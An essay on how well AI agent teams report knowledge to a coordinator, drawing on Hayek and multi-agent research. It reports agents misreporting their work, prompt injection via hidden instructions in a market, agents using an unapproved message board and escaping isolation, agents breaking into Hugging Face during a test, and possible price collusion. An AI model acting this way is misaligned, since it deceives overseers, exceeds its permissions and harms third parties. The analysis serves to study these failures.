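Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied how groups handle facts that only one member knows. *Consilience* (2026) cites a review of these experiments, which found that groups talk much more about what everyone already knows, and make worse decisions when the important facts are split among them. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) turned this kind of experiment into HiddenBench, a test for AI agents.

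In one of its tasks, four agents choose among three places of refuge. All four know that a bridge leads to West City and a tunnel to East Town, that both are ready to take people, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also has one fact of its own:

- the river is just below the bridge
- a dam upstream is about to release water
- a supply truck was heading for the tunnel
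- a fire has blocked the truck

Together these rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the answer is North Hill, which also has a driveway. But an agent that hasn't heard about the dam can learn little from the river's level.

Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7 per cent for a single agent that had all the facts. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67 per cent, so newer models may well do better. The overall scores are less useful than the experiments on why the groups failed, in which Li and colleagues changed how the agents shared information on 18 of the tasks.

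| How the agents shared information | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 4% | 17% |
| Discussion, with an extra agent summarising each round | 24% | 71% |
| Two rounds of exchanging facts and doubts, then a vote | 80% | 73% |
| Every agent disclosed all its facts at the start | 93% | 98% |

The agents could use the facts once they had them, but they didn't bring them up. Asking for disclosure helped less than enforcing it. An instruction to share everything raised the score of GPT-4.1 groups on three tasks from the normal 23 per cent to only 47 per cent. Human groups scored 39 per cent on the same tasks, against 60 per cent for people who had all the facts, so they are not a high standard of comparison.

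Working systems fail in similar ways. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) sorted the failures of seven multi-agent systems into 14 types. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), about 37 per cent of the failures were classed as inter-agent misalignment. Withheld information must account for only part of that share, because the group also includes other types, such as ignoring what another agent has contributed. Cemri and colleagues thought that better models alone would not cure these failures. Their reason, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), is that capable individuals can still fail badly in a badly designed organisation.

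*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) gives some support to that view, at least for small models. It applied the same 14 types to conversations before and after the agents were trained to collaborate. The training made them less likely to ignore each other, but an AI judge still found withheld information in 18.7 per cent of conversations, compared with 18.5 per cent before. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) examined 22 cases in which a fact given to the first agent had disappeared before another agent combined the results. In 21 of them, the first agent had never put the fact into any message.

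Agents can disclose too much. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) counts putting private information into the conversation as a failure when agents work for different people. Two agents that serve rival clinics, for example, shouldn't pool the clinics' patient records.

### Summaries of summaries

A fact that gets into the first summary can still change in the next. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries with the scientific texts they summarized. Three of the ten models, including ChatGPT-4o, drew broader conclusions than the original in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. Most of the models did this even when prompted to be accurate, and the newer ones tended to be worse. If Ruth's agents do the same, "the timing fault caused the duplicates at two clinics" could reach her as "the timing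 fault causes the duplicates". That would hide the dialysis clinic as thoroughly as a total in a table would.

Researchers have also had models play the telephone game, in which each player passes on what the last one wrote. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) borrowed its design from studies of how stories change as people retell them. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) mainly used chains of translations and found that longer chains distorted the text more.

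In those games the first player starts with the whole message, but Ruth's agents have to work out what is true before they can pass it on. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this with six models, including GPT-6 Astra, on 56 small text games with hidden rules. Each attempt at a game, or "life", scores from 0 to 5. An agent with no information fails, while one given the rules in a 300-character note nearly always succeeds, so the notes have enough room for everything that matters.

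One agent played eight lives and remembered them all. In a separate chain of eight agents, each played one life and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. The chain did worse than the single agent with every model. With GPT-6 Astra, it lost 19 per cent of what the single agent had learned, and with weaker models it lost up to 48 per cent. Liu then varied what the writer of each note could read. These are the scores of GPT-6.1 Sol over the last four lives, on the ten games where its chain lost most.

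| What each new player received | Average score |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length, based on the full record of every earlier life | 3.47 |
| The full record, with no note | 4.29 |
| Its own memory, because one agent played all eight lives | 4.24 |

The chain lost 2.59 points in total (4.24 − 1.65). Letting the writer read the full record recovered 1.82 of them (3.47 − 1.65), or 70 per cent. The share was 82 per cent for GPT-6 Astra but only 40 per cent for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. Most of the stronger models' loss therefore came from summarising summaries, and less from the 300-character limit. For these models, replacing the agent caused no loss as long as the new one could read the record.

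Liu argues that a rule that takes several agents' lives to notice first appears as scattered observations. Each agent leaves the observations it can't interpret out of its note, so no later agent can put them together. Asking agents to keep a ledger of confirmed and open questions hardly helped. Longer notes did help, probably because they had room for observations that no agent yet understood.

The games are artificial, and Liu doesn't claim the loss would be the same size in real work. Each of Ruth's leads also reads twenty messages at once, unlike a player in a chain. But her coordinator reads only what the leads have written, so it may lose information in the same way. The obvious remedy is to let the coordinator read the subagents' logs directly, which takes more computing but none of Ruth's time.

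### Claims of work that nobody did

A summary can also be false. Yang, He and colleagues checked 435 reports against the agents' own records in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), using the same collection of sessions as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich. They found that 37 per cent contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the records supported.

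They also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. Of these, 69 per cent overstated how far the agent had succeeded. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong copy of the project. Such a claim is harder to catch than pure invention because the work and the tests were real. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found more blatant examples, such as a report that all tests had passed when the agent had run none.

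*MCAIR* (2026) counts a report of completion as false when it doesn't match the record, whether or not the agent meant to deceive. That is a sensible way to count cases, but the cause matters for reducing them. Yang and colleagues suspect that current training rewards confident statements of success. They cite a system in which one model learned to add assurances of success to its output, which raised its marks from an AI judge but not its accuracy. Soviet managers who reported 100.3 per cent of the plan were responding to a similar reward. Ruth can guess that the reports lean towards success but, unlike the ministry in Crawford and Sobel's model, she doesn't know by how much.

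She has a much better way to check than Moscow did, because the software, not the agent, records each action as it happens. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra both the reports and the records. When asked only to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60 per cent of them. When it was also given a description of the usual patterns in such claims, it caught 87 per cent, and about 91 per cent of its flags were correct.

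But such a check tests only the claims in the report. If an agent truthfully reports that it has removed every duplicate but doesn't mention the dialysis clinic, the report will pass. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that about 75 per cent of failures in multi-agent runs produced plausible but useless output and no error message. The record also has to cover every channel the agents use. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved.

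### The best case for AI reporting

Most of these failures concern summaries, but Ruth can also go back to the complete log, so nobody has to choose the categories in advance. She can get one summary of it for a decision about billing and another for a decision about staffing. According to Anthropic's guide, programmers can also resume a subagent after it has reported, so the lead can ask it a question.

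Liu's results support this case. Each new player received a record of what had appeared on the screen and what earlier players had done, without their reasoning or any explanation. The new player did about as well as if it had played those games itself.

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) shows why access to the underlying facts can matter even when every report is honest. One agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the company delivered. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly reports a 50 per cent chance that the order and the delivery match. Combining the two reports still gives 50 per cent, whether or not they match, while combining the two facts gives the answer. In a more elaborate version with 60 orders, the best way of combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 right answers, and forwarding the facts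 gave 60.

Probabilities were enough when the agents had separate readings from sensors on the same machine, because each reading was evidence by itself. A bank that asks its managers to score borrowers out of ten is in a roughly similar position. Ruth's case is different because the deletions and the billing program's use of duplicates cause trouble only together.

Chu and Shen also measured how much it helps to ask first. Suppose one agent has a table of 1,024 yes-or-no answers and another knows which answer it needs. If the holder of the table doesn't know the question, it has to send about 1,024 bits to be sure of including that answer. If the other agent asks first, the question takes log₂(1,024) = 10 bits and the answer takes one. In a trial with smaller tables and a tight limit on messages, the agents got 100 out of 100 answers right when the question came first, compared with 74 when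 the holder had to send what it could without knowing the question.

Asking first had no advantage when the agents' code was compact enough to fit the whole table into the message. Even with all 1,024 entries, though, the reader got only 22 of 25 answers right, and it needed a larger allowance for reasoning to get all 25. The models were small and anyone can download them, so stronger models would probably make fewer such mistakes.

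It is less clear that people decide better when they can look into the record. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, who found that people had trouble checking an agent's work from a plain list of its actions. An interface designed to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy. In a smaller study, four software engineers paid less attention as the task went on and overlooked details in the assistant's output. Answers on demand might therefore make Ruth more confident in her decisions without making them much better. She may be better at judging whether a goal is right than at finding errors, because she knows what the work is for.

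### The seven obstacles

The table compares AI reporting with the reports that a planning board received.

| Obstacle | Effect of AI reporting | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Too much to read | Reduces it | AI can read far more than Ruth, but the closing messages that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied referred to 9% of actions |
| Delay | Reduces it | Agents can report within minutes, though the lead in Anthropic's 2025 system couldn't redirect subagents while they worked |
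| Aggregation | Removes most of it, if somebody keeps the log and uses it | Chu and Shen: 60 of 60 right with the facts, 44 with probabilities |
| Tacit knowledge | Reduces it | Liu: new agents learned from records of actions without explanations |
| Facts nobody thinks to report | Reduces it somewhat | Li and colleagues: agents failed to mention facts that they could use once they had them |
| Slanted reports | Reduces it | Yang and colleagues: a checker with access to the log caught 87% of false claims |
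| Facts nobody has yet discovered | Leaves it | A log can't contain the result of a trial that nobody has run |

The evidence on tacit knowledge is weaker than it looks, because Liu's rules all fit into 300 characters, unlike tacit knowledge such as the bank manager's unease about a borrower.

All seven entries apply only to what the agents have seen. The nurse at the dialysis clinic may know that the second booking matters only on Tuesdays, when a colleague is away. If nobody has typed that into the diary, it won't be in any log. The clinic might also exaggerate its bookings to keep spare chairs, and an honest agent would then pass the exaggeration on.

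### Questions that nobody thinks to ask

If Ruth asked which clinics enter patients twice on purpose, an agent could find the dialysis clinic in the logs within seconds. But she would ask only if she already suspected that some clinics did this, and having a complete log wouldn't make her suspect it.

Ruth could ask a more general question, such as whether the agents have found any reason to change the instruction. General questions work to some extent. The checker that Yang and colleagues tested found 60 per cent of the false claims with no hint about what to look for, but it only had to compare a report with a record. To answer Ruth's question, an agent needs to know what she would count as a reason, and that depends on what she wants.

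Ruth can therefore help by explaining the purpose along with the task. An agent told only to "get rid of duplicate bookings" has no reason to mention a clinic whose duplicates it can delete without trouble. If Ruth adds "so that clinics can trust the diary to show which chairs and nurses they need", the agent has a reason to mention it, because deleting the nurse's entry would plainly defeat that purpose. Agents have an advantage over a human workforce here, since Ruth can give all 200 of them a twenty-page account of what the company cares about and they will all read it before they start. But they still won't know about anything the account leaves out, such as the contract renewal she discussed over lunch.

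An agent also needs a way to raise what it notices. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) tested a system in which subagents can report their progress to the lead, ask for a change to their task and attach evidence. Removing any one of these lowered the success rate, and removing the evidence lowered it most, because the lead could no longer judge whether the request was sound. Each result is an average of only two runs, so the ranking is tentative. But it makes sense that a bare warning about duplicates would help Ruth less than one that came with the clinic's diary.

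Knowing the purpose is not enough when the relevant facts are in different logs. In HiddenBench, the agent with the river level knew that the group was looking for a safe place but lacked the fact about the dam. Ruth's agents are in the same position if one sees the billing program counting duplicates while another deletes them. One reader needs to see both logs and know the purpose, which is another reason to let the coordinator read the logs directly. But that won't always work. Liu's two strongest models, with their whole history available, scored about half a point below an agent that received the rules, and the other four scored between 1.6 and 2.7 points below it.

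A coordinator that raises things unasked will also raise things that don't matter. Suppose the 200 agents come across 10,000 oddities a day, and ten of them matter to Ruth. If the coordinator flags nine of the ten, but also 2 per cent of the rest, she gets about 209 flags, and only one in 23 is worth her time. At two minutes each, they take her about seven hours. If it still flags nine but only 0.2 per cent of the rest, she gets about 29 flags, nearly a third of them useful, and needs less than an hour.

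The coordinator could get closer to the lower figure by learning from the flags that Ruth dismisses, much as the supermarket's program learned from the orders that store managers changed. But Ruth can correct only what it shows her. If it treats the dialysis clinic as one more untidy diary and never flags it, she may not find the mistake until the clinic complains.

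## Can delegation or prices replace reports to a centre?

Ruth doesn't need to hear about the dialysis clinic if the agent that finds it makes the right decision without her. Hayek's remedy for the planner's ignorance was to leave decisions like this to the man on the spot, with prices to guide him. Ruth could try something similar by giving her agents looser instructions, and budgets to spend on whatever is scarce.

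### Instructions that leave room

Hayek thought delegation, the first half of this remedy, applied inside organisations as well as in markets. In *Cosmos and Taxis*, a chapter of *Rules and Order* (1973), he argued that a director must want his staff to use knowledge he lacks. The director should therefore prescribe only each person's function, the purpose of the work and a few general points of method, and "leave the detail to be decided by the individuals". The more complex the organisation, the more it has to rely on rules instead of specific orders.

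In exchange, the director gives up control of the details. In his 1964 essay *Kinds of Order in Society*, Hayek compared a market to a crystal. Nobody can build a crystal by placing each molecule, but people can create the conditions in which one forms, without choosing where a particular molecule ends up. A company's director has more control than that, but may still have less than he wants.

Hayek also distinguished the rules of an organisation from those of a market. Market rules, such as the law of contract, apply to everybody and serve no particular purpose, so a tin user doesn't need to know what other people are trying to achieve. An organisation's rules fill the gaps between its commands, and its members have to interpret them in light of its purposes. Ruth's agents work under an organisation's rules, so they need to know her company's purposes.

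She could write her instruction about duplicate bookings as a detailed command:

> Every night, find bookings at the same clinic with the same patient and start time. Keep the oldest, delete the rest and report how many you deleted.

Or she could write it in the way Hayek recommended:

> You are responsible for the diary. Clinics must be able to rely on it when they prepare for the day. Find out why patients appear twice and fix the cause. Remove a booking only if you have evidence that nobody meant to make it, and keep a copy for thirty days. Consult the billing agent before changing anything that the billing program reads.

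An agent that follows the first version will delete the dialysis clinic's second entries, because they fit the description exactly. An agent that follows the second version has a reason to keep them, because the clinic needs both the chair and the nurse to prepare for the day. Ruth didn't have to know that any clinic books nurses this way.

The second version has drawbacks. The agent has to investigate each case, and it may leave thousands of real duplicates in place because it can't be sure about them. Ruth can confirm in a minute that no two bookings match, but it is harder for her to confirm that clinics can rely on the diary. A purpose is also not enough by itself, as Anthropic found when two of its subagents duplicated each other's research. Each agent also needs its own function, which is on Hayek's list.

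### A market inside a computer

Good instructions still don't determine which of 200 agents should get something they all want. Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, proposed that programs should buy and sell computing resources. In their scheme, a machine's owner charges programs for processor time and memory, programs charge each other for services, and the user at the end of the chain pays for everything. They called such systems "agoric", from the Greek word for a marketplace.

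One of their complaints about existing computers applies well to AI agents. A simple operating system shares the processor equally among all running processes. If two agents share a machine and one of them starts nine helpers, that agent and its helpers get ten elevenths of the processor's time. The agent would gain nothing by dividing itself up like this if it had to pay for the time.

Prices can also guide choices that a central scheduler has too little information to make. Suppose an agent needs the result of a long calculation three times an hour, and each run costs 2p. Storing the result saves 6p an hour, so the agent should store it while the memory costs less than that. If the price rises to 8p an hour, the agent should delete the result and repeat the calculation when needed. Like Hayek's tin users, it doesn't need information about the cause, which might be a failed memory chip or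 another team's large job.

A companion paper by Drexler and Miller (1988), *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*, describes processor scheduling by auction. A job's bid can rise automatically while the job waits, so even an unimportant job eventually runs.

Miller and Drexler didn't want to put a price on everything, because bargaining and bookkeeping also take computing time, and for a small enough task they use more than they save. They therefore expected "islands of central direction in a sea of trade", much like firms in an economy. They also noted that if one person owns the machine and all the programs, the owner is only paying themselves. Ruth's company would be in that position, so for her the only benefit of charging would be the information in the prices.

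### Three agents and one machine

Suppose Ruth's company has a fast machine that can do one job tonight. Three agents want it. The two that don't get it can use ordinary machines from eight tomorrow morning, at 5 credits an hour.

| Job | Hours on ordinary machines | Most the agent should bid |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the timing fault | 10 | 50 credits |
| Recalculate a month of bills | 6 | 30 credits |
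| Check one clinic's diary | 1 | 5 credits |

The price starts at zero and rises until only one bidder is left. The diary agent drops out at 5 credits and the billing agent at 30, so the timing-fault agent gets the machine for 30. The other two jobs will cost 35 credits tomorrow. That total would have been 55 if the billing agent had got the machine, and 80 if the diary agent had got it by asking first. The auction finds the cheapest arrangement without any agent describing its job.

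Ruth gets one number from all this, the price of 30 credits. That is what a second fast machine would have saved her tonight, so she can compare it with the cost of renting one. The next night, the finance department might need the machine for its annual accounts and push the price to 120. The timing-fault agent would then use the ordinary machines for 50, without hearing about the accounts.

But a coordinating agent could have done just as well by asking each of the three for its highest bid and comparing 50, 30 and 5. Ruth's company also owns the machine, hands out the credits and runs the auction, which makes the arrangement more like Lange's planning board than a free market. Prices become more useful when there are hundreds of resources. Each agent then only has to decide what to do at the prices it faces, whereas a coordinator collecting full reports would have to ask each agent what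 it would do at every other price as well.

### Can AI agents learn from a price?

Kiesling's Knowledge Problem describes a simulation by Imas and Krishnan that gives some support to using prices against congestion. Everyone in the simulated market used an AI agent, and the agents got in each other's way so much that welfare fell by 88 per cent. They didn't develop prices on their own, but adding a price mechanism recovered most of the loss. Kiesling calls this "Hayek, vindicated in silico", which is half right, because the price worked but someone outside the market had to see the congestion and design the remedy.

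Working out what other traders know from a price is harder. Galanis (2026) tested this in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, using three AI traders and a share that paid 1 if a company's profits passed a target and 0 if they didn't. Whether profits passed the target depended on three yes-or-no facts, such as whether sales in one country had exceeded a million. Each fact was equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable.

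In one version, three traders each knew one fact, and the share paid only if all three facts were favourable, as they were in this case. The first trader knows only its own fact, so it should put the chance of a payout at ½ × ½ and trade until the price is 0.25. The second trader can reason that the first would have pushed the price to zero if its fact had been unfavourable. The second therefore knows that two facts are favourable and should trade up to 0.5. The third can infer the other two facts in the same way and take the price to 1, which reflects everything the three traders know.

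In the most difficult version, each trader knew two of the facts, and the share paid only if exactly two of the three were favourable. All three were again favourable, so the correct price was zero. The first two traders should each set the price at 0.5. The third then has to realise that the second would have pushed it to 1 if the fact hidden from the third had been unfavourable.

Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets with eight models. In the two easiest versions, the median market's final probability for the right answer was close to 1. It was 0.73 in the version where all three facts had to be favourable and were, and 0.5, no better than chance, in the hardest version. In April 2026 Galanis ran 576 more markets with three of the strongest models then available, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They did better in the three easier versions but not in the hardest, where prices that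 had strongly favoured the wrong answer were now mostly close to 0.5. Human subjects fail at about the same point, since most can manage no more than two steps of this kind of reasoning.

Hayek didn't require this much of prices. An agent bidding for a fast machine only has to respond to the price, whereas Galanis's traders had to work out the reasons behind it. Ruth would therefore do better to use prices for rationing machines and ask her agents for facts, since three yes-or-no answers would have settled each of these markets. She would have to insist on the answers, though, because letting the traders post public comments didn't make the prices more accurate, and their comments were usually much shorter than their private reasoning.

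### Agents that take the first offer

Ordinary shopping ought to be easier, because a buyer only has to compare offers. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) built a simulated market where customers' AI agents bought restaurant meals or contractors' services from businesses' AI agents. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

Each customer valued an order at twice its average price if the business had everything the customer asked for, and at nothing otherwise. An order that costs $12 on average is therefore worth $24. If an agent finds it for $9, the customer gains $15, but if the restaurant lacks the parking the customer needs, the customer loses the $9.

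When the researchers gave each buying agent the three businesses that best suited its customer, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. Lengthening the list of search results from three to a hundred also reduced customers' gains, by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

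The agents also bought far too quickly. In a test of whether the order of offers mattered, they accepted the first one they received between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Price has little effect on who makes the sale in such a market. A restaurant that cuts its price from $12 to $9 gains nothing if its offer arrives second, and would do better to spend the money on answering faster. Hayek's argument depends on buyers turning to substitutes when a price rises, and these agents often didn't look at them.

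Some of them were also easy to trick. When a business hid false instructions in its description, GPT-4o and two small open models often sent it all their payments, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every trick. These models date from 2025, and stronger ones may well compare more offers before buying. A rule requiring agents to wait for several offers might also help, but again someone outside the market would have to notice the problem and write the rule.

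### Teams with and without a coordinator

Agents can also coordinate without prices or a boss, by talking to each other as equals. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared this with other arrangements in 260 combinations of model, task and type of team. They gave every arrangement the same tools and a similar total computing budget. The table compares each type of team's performance with a single agent's.

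| Task | Team with a coordinator | Team that debates as equals | Agents with no contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +75% | +57% |
| Web research | 0% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | −1% | +6% | −11% |
| Repairing software | −3% | −5% | −15% |
| Planning in a game | −50% | −42% | −70% |

The type of task mattered far more than whether the team had a coordinator. Teams with a coordinator did between 81 per cent better and 50 per cent worse than a single agent, but they never differed from the debating teams by more than 9 percentage points on the same task.

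Financial analysis divides up well because one agent can read a company's official filings while another follows the news. The game doesn't divide up well. A single agent made an object in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting it. A team that shared out these steps used much of its budget on messages. Ruth's problem looks more like the game, since a change to the diary affects the bills and the bills show which changes are safe.

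Repairing software is the task closest to her agents' work, and no team beat a single agent at it. That result is less certain than the others because each combination attempted only 20 problems. Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45 per cent of a task's problems. If that holds for newer models, which can solve more problems alone, fewer tasks will justify a team.

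A coordinator might still be worth having as a checker. Kim and colleagues estimated the extra work caused by coordination failures at a factor of 4.4 for teams with a coordinator, 7.8 for debating teams and 17.2 for agents with no contact. But the teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's rate, so these factors exaggerate the difference in results. They also didn't help predict performance once the researchers had allowed for other features of the teams.

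This study offers little support for Hayek's argument because the debating teams, though decentralised, had no prices, and every agent worked towards a goal that someone had already set.

### What a bid leaves out

A price shows how scarce something is, given what the bidders want. Suppose that in the auction for the fast machine, the diary agent's clinic is the dialysis clinic, which opens at seven, an hour before the ordinary machines are free. If the check comes too late, the clinic may not have enough nurses for its patients. Ruth would pay 500 credits to prevent that. But the agent has counted only the cost of machine time, so it still drops out at 5 credits and the wrong job wins, even though the auction itself has worked as it should.

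Ruth could prevent this if she knew about the clinic and told the agents how much lateness matters. Otherwise she has to rely on the diary agent to see why seven o'clock matters and raise its own bid. It can do that only if it knows the purpose of its work, so even with prices, Ruth still needs to give it an instruction like the longer one above.

Bids among agents may also be less informative than bids among people. A merchant who pays too much for tin becomes poorer, whereas an agent that pays too much for a machine uses up credits that Ruth will replace on Monday. If its training rewarded it only for finishing jobs, it might bid its whole weekly budget of 200 credits for a machine that saves it 50. Once several agents do this, the price reflects the size of their budgets more than what they need. The depot managers' padded requests were likewise a poor guide to what they needed.

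Miller and Drexler had a partial answer. They wrote that the goal of charging programs is to guide their choices, "not to make software sweat." Charges can guide an agent that doesn't fear poverty, as long as it treats credits as standing for something Ruth could use elsewhere. She could encourage that by subtracting the credits an agent spends from the score she gives its work. But an agent that cares about the score might then skip an expensive test she would have wanted it to run.

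Agents could also learn to distort prices. Hadfield and Koh describe experiments in which independent pricing programs settled on prices above the competitive level, and they cite evidence of the same behaviour at German petrol stations after 2017. Ruth's bidders could instead keep the price too low. If the three agents took turns winning the fast machine for 1 credit, each would save credits, and Ruth would conclude from the price that she had no shortage of machines.

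### When the agent wants something else

Bansal and colleagues attribute the losses in their market to mistakes, since each agent was trying to help its customer. Delegation is riskier when an agent has aims of its own. Dessein's case for delegation assumes that the centre knows how much the two sides' aims conflict. Ruth doesn't know this, because, as Hadfield and Koh point out, the rewards developers use in training are incomplete too, and nobody can be sure what an agent is optimising.

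The gap can be large. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's report of August 2026 found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that had been set up wrongly. Security tests reward agents for breaking into things, so these incidents don't show how often an agent that tidies diaries would do anything similar. But they do show that Ruth can't assume her agents want what she wants.

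### Putting a limit on the loss

Supporters of delegation can reply that Ruth doesn't have to trust her agents completely if she can limit the damage they can do. She could do this with a combination of fixed rules, budgets and spot checks, none of which requires her to know what each agent knows.

Miller and Drexler noticed that software has an advantage over society because it can make some actions impossible, while a law can only punish people who break it. Ruth could deny her agents permission to delete anything and have the bookings they remove kept for thirty days. She could also limit each of her 200 agents to 20 removals a day, or 4,000 in total. If 3 per cent of these removals are mistakes, checking 100 at random would give her a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake.

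If the only mistakes are ten bookings at the dialysis clinic, her chance of finding one falls to about 22 per cent. But the clinic can complain and she can restore the bookings, so the rule protects them even though she has never looked at them or heard of the clinic. The rule answers Hayek's problem because its writer needs to know only that some removals will be wrong, not which ones.

The protection works only if somebody notices a mistake in time. If Ruth restores a Tuesday booking on Wednesday, the patient has already missed the treatment. She could tell the agents to leave the next week's appointments alone, which would give clinics time to object, but real duplicates would then stay in that week's diary and clinics would go on complaining about them.

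Budgets are less useful for this purpose because they limit only what an agent spends, and the harm it does with the money can be much greater. They stop an agent from wasting computing time or starting a thousand helpers, but emptying a clinic's diary might cost less than one credit.

Rules also have to hold against an agent that has a reason to get round them. The agents that used the unapproved message board at OpenAI were supposed to be isolated from each other, but their isolation was incomplete. Spot checks have a similar weakness, because the calculations behind them assume that an agent behaves the same way whether or not it expects a check.

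The reply is therefore convincing for an agent that can only move bookings into a store. It is much weaker for an agent with a web browser and passwords to other companies' systems, because a single action could do more damage than Ruth's company could pay for.
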